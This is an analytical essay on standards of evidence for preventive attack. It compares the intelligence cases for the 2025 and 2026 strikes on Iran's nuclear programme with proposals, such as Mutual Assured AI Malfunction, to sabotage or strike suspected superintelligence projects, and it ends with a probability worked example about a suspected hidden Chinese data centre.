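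On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. According to DW, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution, and 11 of the 35 members abstained. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), mainly concerns old work. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared, and Iran had cleaned up sites and given explanations that the agency did not find credible. The agency concluded that three of the sites were part of a secret, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran then stored leftover material or contaminated equipment at one of them until 2018, and nobody outside Iran knew where the items went after that.

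The board therefore found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, but it did not find that Iran was building weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the agency had reported on 31 May that it had "no credible indications" of a current programme like Iran's earlier one. The board also supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

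The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) thought the agency had been too gentle. It objected that the report omitted that Iran had begun the underground enrichment plant at Fordow to make weapons-grade uranium under its old weapons plan, and had continued the project in secret after formally ending the plan. This history is good evidence of what Iran originally wanted Fordow for, but weaker evidence of a decision in 2025 to build a bomb, because Iran's leaders could have settled for being able to build one quickly.

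Iran responded to the board's resolution by announcing another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. It declared the plant to the agency on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They never saw it because Israel began bombing on 13 June.

### "Not building" and "very close"

Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told senators on 25 March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iranians were discussing nuclear weapons more openly, which had probably encouraged officials who wanted them. She described Iran's stock of enriched uranium as unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons.

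Announcing the attack on 13 June, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that in recent months Iran had taken steps "it has never taken before" to turn its enriched uranium into weapons (Israel Hayom, 2025). He said Iran could have a weapon within a year or within a few months, according to i24NEWS. But Davenport (2025) wrote after the strikes, in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, that neither Israel nor the United States had presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build one.

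In 2002 American analysts were confident that Saddam wanted a bomb, and wrongly concluded that he was rebuilding the means to make one. In Iran, by contrast, inspectors had measured the uranium, and the open question was whether the leadership would use it for a weapon. Better intelligence could have revealed an order to build one only if Khamenei had given it.

On 17 June a reporter asked President Donald Trump about Gabbard's testimony. Trump said he did not care what she had said and that Iran had been "very close" to having a weapon. Gabbard then insisted that she and Trump agreed. An official from her office told FactCheck.org that a country could be very close to a bomb without currently building one. Vice President JD Vance said that much had changed since March and that Iran had enriched uranium far beyond any civilian need.

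The official was right that the two statements were compatible, because Gabbard had described what Iran was doing and Trump had described how quickly it could finish a bomb. But if a short breakout time was reason enough to attack, the government no longer had to show that Iran had decided to build one.

Breakout time also does not explain the date of the attack. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, had put it at one to two weeks in July 2024. By June 2025 Iran had enough material for more bombs, but the time it needed for the first had hardly changed. On Vance's point, Kimball said that the agencies still believed in June that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. Trump eventually stopped trying to reconcile the statements. When a reporter pointed out on 20 June that the agencies had no evidence that Iran was building a weapon, he said the agencies were wrong.

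There is still a serious argument that a very short breakout time is dangerous in itself. A government that expects to have years can wait for signs that the other side has decided to build a bomb, but if Iran needed only a week, it might make weapons-grade uranium between two inspections and hide it. A workshop for turning the uranium into a bomb is much smaller than an enrichment plant, so by the time anyone noticed, an attacker might not be able to find either the uranium or the workshop.

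Even then, the decision depends on how likely Iran was to build a bomb. Under the threshold formula, an attack that only delayed the programme would need much stronger evidence than one that ended it, and might not be worthwhile at all. The case for the strikes therefore depended heavily on how much damage they could do.

### How much the June strikes achieved

Israel bombed the Natanz enrichment plant and other sites, and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, but it had no bombs that could reach Fordow. On 21 June, Washington time, the United States attacked Fordow with its largest conventional bomb, which it had never before used in war, and also struck Natanz and Isfahan. Trump declared that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. Other assessments of the damage varied widely.

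| Source | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked report | A few months | Delay to the nuclear programme |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, 29 June | A matter of months | Time until Iran could enrich uranium again |
| Pentagon, 2 July | One to two years | Delay to the nuclear programme |
| Gabbard | Years | Time to rebuild Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan |
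| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, 25 June | Many years | Delay to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |

Some of these estimates are compatible. Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative* points out that Iran would not have to rebuild all three sites to make a weapon. It might need years to restore them, but only months to start enriching again in a smaller plant. Some Israeli officials believed that Iran already had small secret plants.

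The timing of the assessments also mattered. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote its report within a day of the American strikes, with low confidence and without coordinating with other agencies. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, later cited new information from a source who had been reliable in the past. But the administration also had a political interest in how the damage was assessed. Trump had announced the result before anyone could have assessed the damage, and the White House called the leaked report "flat-out wrong" and planned to share less intelligence with Congress.

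The largest disagreement was about the uranium. The leaked report said Iran had moved much of it before the attack, according to press accounts. Vance admitted that the United States did not know whether the strikes had destroyed it, and said the aim had been to bury it. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, reportedly told senators that no American bomb could destroy the deepest tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran may have stored some of the uranium.

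The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the uranium's location hardly mattered, because the strikes had destroyed the plant that Iran needed to turn it into metal for a bomb. His argument was reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the case for attacking. Officials had cited the uranium before the strikes as proof that Iran was very close to a weapon, and Rubio was now reassuring people by pointing to steps that Iran had not yet taken. Inspectors had confirmed in May that equipment for making uranium metal at Isfahan was ready to run, but that Iran had not put any uranium into it.

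The attacks also ended the inspections that had documented Iran's capability so well. The IAEA stopped its field work for safety reasons when the bombing began, and Iran's parliament passed a law against cooperating with the agency. Inspectors later returned to many undamaged sites, but when the agency's board demanded information about the uranium in November 2025, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Governments now had to guess at a stock that inspectors had been measuring a few months earlier, much as they had to guess about Iraq after 1998.

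### The grounds for war in February 2026

On 28 February 2026, while talks on a nuclear deal were under way, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The attack killed Khamenei and started a much longer war, in which Iran's retaliation reached data centres in the Gulf. Trump said that he had acted against an "imminent threat" and that Iran had been weeks away from a nuclear bomb, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US intelligence confirms Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment*.

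On 18 March Gabbard presented the agencies' annual threat assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The written and spoken versions described Iran's nuclear work before the war differently:

| Version | What Iran was doing before the war |
|---|---|
| Published threat assessment | "Intending to try to recover" from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure |
| Gabbard's written testimony | Making no effort to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium |
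| Gabbard's spoken testimony | "Trying to recover" from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure |

The first version is from Gabbard's office, ODNI (2026). The second is from ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). In it, she also wrote that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that cement now closed the entrances to the bombed underground sites. The third is from *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026).

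The three versions can all be true if Iran wanted to recover, and perhaps was repairing other facilities, but had not started on enrichment. Even so, someone who only listened to the hearing would have got a more alarming picture than someone who read the testimony. Senator Mark Warner asked Gabbard why she had left out the passage about enrichment, and she said that "time was running long", Defense One (2026) reported. Warner accused her of omitting the parts that contradicted the president. When Senator Jon Ossoff questioned her, she confirmed that the written finding was the agencies' assessment, according to Zeale.

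Americans first saw excerpts from the classified estimate on Iraq in 2003, four months after the invasion. This time senators had the written testimony the evening before the hearing and could question Gabbard about the difference, but the war was already in its third week.

Gabbard would not say whether Iran had been weeks away from a weapon. She told Congress that only the president could determine what counted as an imminent threat, and repeated this the next day, according to ABC News. The president has to decide how much danger to accept, but how long Iran would need to make a bomb is a factual question that intelligence agencies are supposed to help answer. One of Gabbard's senior aides had resigned the day before the Senate hearing, saying there had been no imminent threat.

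### The case for the war

The administration's case was stronger than Gabbard's written sentence suggests. Analysts could watch the bombed plants for signs of rebuilding, but a secret plant would be harder to detect. Iran had hidden nuclear work before, and nobody outside the country could account for its uranium or many of its centrifuges. If it had gathered enough of both in a secret plant, it could have been weeks from having weapons-grade uranium. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Gabbard also told senators Iran still intended to rebuild its enrichment programme.

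Netanyahu also said that Iran had been planning to move missile and nuclear production so deep under a mountain that even American B-2 bombers could not reach it, United with Israel reported. He said that Israel had killed eight more scientists working on the weapon itself.

These arguments show only that Iran could have been close to a bomb, whereas Trump had said that it was. His own agencies had found no effort to rebuild enrichment, and even with enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, Iran would still have needed months to build a weapon by most estimates. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors was weak evidence of secret work, because a country that had just been bombed at its declared sites might have refused anyway. Digging deeper underground was also ambiguous, because a government might do it to protect a bomb programme or to protect any nuclear programme from a third round of bombing.

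Netanyahu's claim about the scientists concerned work on the weapon itself, which would be direct evidence of intent. If outsiders had been able to check the claim, it could have justified much more confidence than the breakout time did.

The argument for attacking had also changed since June 2025, when officials could point to working centrifuges and a measured stock of uranium. In 2026 the known plants were in ruins, so Iran could break out within weeks only if it had a hidden plant, and American intelligence had not reported finding one. The first strikes had reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they had also made it harder to show that Iran was not enriching in secret.

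### The record by December 2026

Three months of war left these questions largely unanswered. In its first report since the fighting began, the IAEA made no major changes to its assessment of Iran's programme, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change*. Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026) quoted Grossi as saying in June that inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen".

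By November, inspections had not resumed at the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said no technical obstacle prevented visits to the bombed plants. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption confused the victim with the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iranian state television's Press TV. Iran also cited security concerns and an American reward for information about its nuclear programme.

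The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025, when the first strikes began. In September 2026 it reported that it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Some of the uranium may be under rubble, and Iran may have moved some of it.

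Reuters reported that in November 2026 the agency told its members it still did not know exactly where the plant that inspectors had been due to visit on 13 June 2025 was, or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels at Isfahan. If Iran had already installed centrifuges there, it may have had a way to enrich uranium after the known plants were gone. If the plant was an empty hall, the argument that Iran was weeks from a bomb in February 2026 is weaker, because Iran lacked one of the more plausible ways to make one that quickly.

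Inspectors could settle much of this by visiting the tunnels and measuring whatever uranium they found. They would have more trouble establishing whether Iran had begun weapons work before June 2025, as Netanyahu claimed. They would probably need Iranian documents, testimony from surviving scientists or the intelligence behind Israel's claim. Even this evidence might show only that some scientists were preparing for an order that Khamenei had not given.

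## Proposals to sabotage or strike suspected AI projects

Inspectors in Iran could at least measure the uranium, but an AI project has no single material that shows how dangerous it is, and the same computers can answer customers' questions or help design weapons. Since 2023, several writers have nevertheless argued that governments will, or should, disable AI projects they think are becoming too powerful.

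Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made an early proposal of this kind in *Time* in 2023. He called for an international agreement to halt work on the most advanced AI, and wrote that the countries that signed it should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the proposal assumes governments could detect dangerous progress and stop it in time.

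### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most widely discussed proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might develop weapons that could overwhelm its rivals or disarm their nuclear forces. If that state lost control of the system instead, everyone would be in danger. Because either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect them to sabotage the project before it is finished, and they expect states that understand this to hold back.

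*Superintelligence Strategy* describes escalating steps a state could take against a rival's AI project, and calls the approach Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The state would begin by spying on the project, then secretly interfere with training, the long computation in which an AI system learns. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Some leaders might then consider physical attacks, which the paper calls "likely unnecessary", or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

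Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), they threaten a preventive attack based on a forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM mainly as a prediction, and write that it "already describes" the position of the leading AI powers. But they also recommend that states improve their ability to mount cyberattacks on AI projects, and build data centres far from cities to limit the harm from an attack. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the claim that states will behave this way from the claim that the resulting standoff is the safest path to superintelligence, which could be false even if the first is true.

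According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state can expect to lose its AI project to an attack if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. The most easily alarmed government therefore sets the standard of evidence for attacking. If three rivals each have a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 27 percent.

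### What outsiders could see

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would often misjudge their rivals' progress. Chips, data centres and total computing power are the easiest things to watch, but they are poor guides to how close a project is to superintelligence. In his example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage a suspected breakthrough, when China is only building a national cloud computing service.

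A false negative is just as easy to imagine. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had required much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms. The release surprised senior American officials, and counting data centres would have given little warning of it.

As evidence for monitoring computing power, Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This is a good reason to think that a country with few chips will struggle to lead in AI. It is much less useful for judging a particular building full of chips, which might be training a new system or serving millions of customers with an old one.

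Spies could get better evidence from inside a company, such as its code and its researchers' messages. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be easy, because security at most AI companies is weak. But Arnold notes that a state spying on a rival's project could also steal its secrets and use them to catch up, so the rival may treat the spying as hostile. The rival also has reason to spread false information that makes its project look less advanced. If the spying state expects this, it may discount honest reassurances too, much as American analysts discounted Iraq's.

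He also worries that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before anyone abroad understood what had happened. A government that feared this and had only ambiguous signs would have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking at once. Each side would know that the other faced the same choice, which would give both a further reason to attack first.

Inspections could relieve some of this pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project was following agreed rules, without revealing commercial or military secrets. They argue that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand such inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it could detect only with the inspections it is demanding. The state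 could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, but that would be closer to blackmail.

### Where to draw the line

A deterrent threat usually needs a red line, a point that the other side knows it must not cross. Hendrycks has proposed drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. He and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion", because each generation of AI would design the next, and they consider it the most likely way for one state to leap ahead.

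MIRI thinks this line comes too late and is too unclear. An AI system that can program well is an ordinary commercial product and also most of what a company needs to automate its research. The breakout time between permitted work and a decisive advantage could therefore be very short. Progress towards the line is also gradual, so a state could hand a little more of its research to AI every month without ever giving its rivals an obvious moment to act.

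Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, wrote in October that the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably already visible, since AI coding agents now play a crucial part in building AI. If so, an attacker could learn little from evidence that a rival is using AI this way, because every serious developer does. The attacker would need to know how much of the work people still do and whether using AI is speeding up the rival's progress.

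Even the developers would struggle to answer some of the questions a foreign government would ask. MIRI points out that developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and that they often find ways to make a model more capable after training it.

MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could detect these activities more easily, but they are much weaker evidence of danger, since an innocent cloud company would also cross the line. That matters less under a treaty that bans such data centres, because building one is itself the violation. For a government acting alone on suspicion, it would greatly lower the standard of evidence.

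Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because both the attacker and the victim know when a power grid has been taken down, while a company that makes its programming tools a little better may not know that a foreign government considers this a step towards war.

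They also argue that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it. But a government would then also have time to test its suspicion before acting. The case for striking early is strongest if the recursion takes days or weeks, but MIRI argues that in that case nobody may be able to detect it and respond.

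### How much sabotage would achieve

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch training closely and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI also cites tabletop exercises in which the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never halted either. These exercises are weak evidence because there were few of them and the players' assumptions determined the result.

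Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarises a critique he wrote with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They judged that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well keep going and hope to finish first.

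Hendrycks and colleagues answer that AI projects are unusually vulnerable to attack. They argue that a data centre above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground could take three to five times as long. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat of attack would be useful even if it only slowed a rival or steered it away from the riskiest methods.

In the threshold formula, this is a disagreement about *s*, the share of the harm that an attack would avert. If sabotage delays a project by only a few months, *s* is probably small and a government needs much stronger evidence before acting. A few months could still be valuable if states used them to negotiate or to make the technology safer. But between nuclear powers, the possible harm from retaliation is so large that a short delay might not justify a physical attack even on a project that was certainly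 dangerous.

### Whether the threat makes war more likely

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worried most that both sides would watch each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and that misperceptions would multiply. They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from racing to superintelligence. If one state could soon dominate the others, they argue, its rivals would be tempted to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They say clear warnings, inspections and small first steps would at least make mistakes less likely. This is a good defence of the prediction that states will be tempted to attack, but a weaker defence of the recommendation that they develop better ways to do so, because a government with a tested cyberweapon may use it on weaker evidence than it would need to fire a missile.

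What they would count as evidence is also a concern. If a rival protected its project against sabotage and refused demands for openness, they write, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But companies have commercial reasons to protect valuable secrets, and any government that had just heard threats of sabotage would tell its laboratories to improve their security. Both behaviours are likely whether or not the project is dangerous. Treating them as confirmation would put the burden of proof on the accused, as the Security Council did with Iraq.

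Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption" of Iran's nuclear programme. Those strikes were preventive by the usual definition, and they ended the inspections that had been measuring Iran's uranium. Sabotaging an AI project might similarly leave the attacker less able to tell whether the danger had passed, because the developers would look for the intruder, close security gaps and perhaps move their work.

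Mazarr proposes almost the opposite policy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would invest heavily in monitoring the other's work and protecting its own data centres and infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a related case for preparing to withstand whatever happens instead of trying to win or restrict the race. A country that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to strike before it happened.

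This alternative also depends on a forecast of how superintelligence will develop, which nobody has yet seen happen in full. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate. If he is right, governments face no imminent deadline for a strike and can keep learning and adjusting. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a small lead could suddenly become overwhelming, a promise not to attack would be hard to keep.

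### How likely an attack is

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has quantified the argument. He assumes that the United States leads and that China is considering sabotage.

| Step | Delaney's estimate, if the earlier steps happen | Chance of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
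| China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

Delaney gives the final figure as the chance that MAIM will work roughly as predicted. His estimates also imply a 17 percent chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. The final figure is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. It would be 15 percent if every estimate were 10 points lower and 39 percent if every estimate were 10 points higher.

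The first step is partly a matter of intelligence assessment. Delaney thinks Chinese spies could probably follow the technical work in American laboratories but would find it far harder to predict the effects of an unprecedented technology. Governments worried about Iraq or Syria at least knew what a nuclear bomb would do. A government worried about an AI project would have to estimate how advanced it was and how much power it would bring.

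In their 2025 RAND study of preventive attack, Burdette and Demelash found that a preventive war over advanced AI is unlikely in absolute terms. This does not contradict Delaney, because most of the sabotage he has in mind would fall well short of war. Rendall and colleagues also see reasons for doubt: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the project, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Neither country seems likely to start a war over activity that looks harmless.

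Rendall and colleagues make one exception. If it were evident that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves, a state might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. But in 1962 American aircraft had photographed the missiles. AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, as Rendall and colleagues stress, and assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Leaders may therefore be unlikely to get the evidence that would make them most willing to fight, though they could still convince themselves that they had it.

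In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks showed that data centres are vulnerable and that a state at war may target them. They are very weak evidence of how much proof a government would want before attacking a suspected AI project, because Iran was retaliating in a war already under way and was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain also had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

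### Advice given against a deadline

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise that tested how people might react to such a warning. Participants advised the US president about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches human performance on a wide range of tasks. They first received intelligence that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then they learned that an American company believed it had already achieved AGI and wanted government help.

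Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left to act, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its normal procedures. Others worried more about the technology's safety and were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

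An aggressive response did not necessarily mean an attack, since participants also discussed speeding up American work. Participants with the same intelligence reports gave different advice because they disagreed about how much time was available. However, the exercise was not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show that a shorter deadline by itself made people accept weaker evidence. The normal procedures that participants were ready to bypass presumably included some of the checks on whether the Chinese programme could meet its 12-month target. Predd and colleagues report that participants knew they had to judge such technical claims and wanted the government to get better at it.

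The scenario was also probably easier than a real case would be, because it included a report that Chinese leaders had made the decision. American intelligence never had that kind of evidence about an Iranian bomb.

### The CNAS report and its headlines

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS study of how AGI might affect relations between the United States and China. In the executive summary, he recommends that the US government rehearse a hypothetical crisis to work out "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends better ways to track the inputs to AGI, and diplomatic channels with China.

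Many headlines turned the study into a call for war. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes it as suggesting strikes. The Chinese news site Guancha ran the headline *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), or "'Extremely reckless': US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centres".

Stokes wanted the government to study the option of physical strikes, including strikes before China had achieved AGI, but the headlines exaggerate his position. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* reports that he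 also called physical strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Planning an attack is different from recommending one, although a plan can make an attack easier to choose in a crisis.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres over how China might or might not use them in future. Several points in CNAS's summary give his caution some support because they weaken the case for a strike based on early signs. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists only for the sake of argument, not as a forecast. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it is not the central goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. He adds that AGI may not arrive suddenly or observably, and that the first country to build it would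 not automatically become dominant.

At an online event in early September, Stokes said that American agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. If officials set that standard in advance, they could at least compare their evidence with it when told that time was running out.

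## What the Iraq error implies for evidence about a suspected AI project

Officials who set a standard of evidence in advance would still have to judge how much each piece of evidence counted towards it. American analysts badly misjudged the evidence about Iraq. One published suspicion about a site in Beijing is detailed enough to check for the same mistakes.

### The Beijing Military City example

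China is building a military complex of about 1,500 acres south-west of Beijing, roughly ten times the size of the Pentagon. According to SAN's *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*, which summarises a Financial Times report, intelligence officers think it could be a command centre and a bunker for a nuclear war.

Joe Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggested that the site could also hide a data centre for training AGI. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and was giving his personal opinion in a newsletter. He argued that heavy security would look normal at a military base, that satellites could not see underground construction, and that a nearby lake could provide cooling water and partly mask the heat. He also argued that AI training works best on one huge campus, because chips that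 are far apart lose time exchanging data.

Webster's assessment of the site was more careful than the 2002 estimate on Iraq, which stated guesses as facts. He wrote that there was "no public evidence" of large-scale AI computing there, and called his review preliminary and non-specialist. He thought the complex was probably a command centre, whatever else it might be, but he gave no probability and proposed no action against it. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, also judged that AGI was unlikely in the near term and found little public evidence that China considered an AGI breakthrough threatening enough to need extreme measures.

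His argument would still be a poor basis for an official finding. Most of it concerns whether the site *could* hold a data centre, much as the American agencies agreed that Iraq *could* use its aluminium tubes in centrifuges. Whether China wants to build AGI in secret is a separate question, and the evidence on China's ambitions is mixed. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes AGI as a top priority for the Communist Party. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a bottom-up movement of scientists who are short of computing power and gradually gaining influence with leaders.

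Even if China strongly wanted AGI, that would not show it was hiding a data centre. It has built others openly, including a cluster in Wuhu where 15 companies had invested $37 billion, according to OODA Loop. Syria was obliged to declare its reactor to inspectors, so it had to hide the reactor to build it undeclared. China has less reason to hide a data centre because it has no such obligation to declare one. Fear of sabotage could give it a reason, but the owner of a harmless project might fear sabotage too.

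The physical signs are also dual-use. A wartime command centre needs guards, deep excavation and cooling whether or not anyone trains AI there.

Webster noted the lack of evidence, then added that a China committed to a covert programme "would seek to conceal any evidence". That is true, and a good reason not to treat the lack of evidence as proof of innocence, but it cannot make a covert programme more likely. The CIA made the mistake of treating the failure to find Iraq's mobile laboratories as a sign that they were well hidden.

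### What weak signs add up to

Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the complex hides an AI project. They then learn of a sign that is 1.5 times as likely if the project exists as if it does not. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 9, or about 14 percent.

| What analysts learn | Probability of a hidden project |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One sign that is 1.5 times likelier if the project exists | 14% |
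| Three independent signs of that strength | 27% |
| Three reports of one such sign, all from the same source | 14% |
| A failed search that had an even chance of finding the project | 5% |

In the first example of the threshold formula, an attack was worthwhile if the probability was above 20 percent. Three independent signs would raise the probability past that threshold, but three reports from one source would not. Miscounting the sources could therefore change the decision.

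Webster's signs are probably not independent, because the size, the security and the digging would all follow from a decision to build an enormous bunker. Analysts should count them as little more than one sign. He raised the idea in his newsletter and his War on the Rocks article, and says he discussed it on the magazine's podcast, *Will Slow and Steady Win the AI Race with China?* (2025). Anyone who came across it in all three places would have heard one man's inference three times, just as officials who read Curveball's many reports were hearing from one source.

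The last row of the table assumes a fairly good search. If Webster's quick review had only a one-in-five chance of finding a real project, finding nothing would lower the probability that one exists only from 10 percent to about 8 percent.

Ten percent is also a generous starting point. If there were a one-in-five chance that China had a secret project on this scale, and a one-in-ten chance that any such project was here, the starting probability would be 2 percent. Three independent signs would raise it only to about 6 percent.

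### What outsiders can see

A large data centre is hard to hide during construction. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how analysts can follow the foundations, steel frame, roof, electrical substations and cooling equipment as they appear. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and FAS concluded that the announcement was premature.

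Outsiders can also estimate how much electricity a site uses. The research institute Epoch AI does this by counting the fans on the site's cooling equipment. The true cooling capacity can be twice the estimate or half of it, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. FAS reports that the method gave 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, against a published figure of 300.

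Chip sales provide another check. OODA Loop cites an Epoch AI estimate that China had about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025 and the United States had about three-quarters. A secret campus with hundreds of thousands of chips would take up a noticeable part of China's share, although smuggled or domestically made chips would be harder to count.

Finding an unknown site is much harder. FAS thinks it may not be feasible to find even very large data centres in satellite pictures without knowing where to look, because the buildings can be too generic. In November 2025, Epoch AI's map covered only about 15 percent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Webster's suspicion is easier to test because he named a place. Analysts could look there for a substation big enough to supply hundreds of megawatts, and could use thermal satellites such as HotSat-2,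 launched in March 2026, to check for waste heat around the lake.

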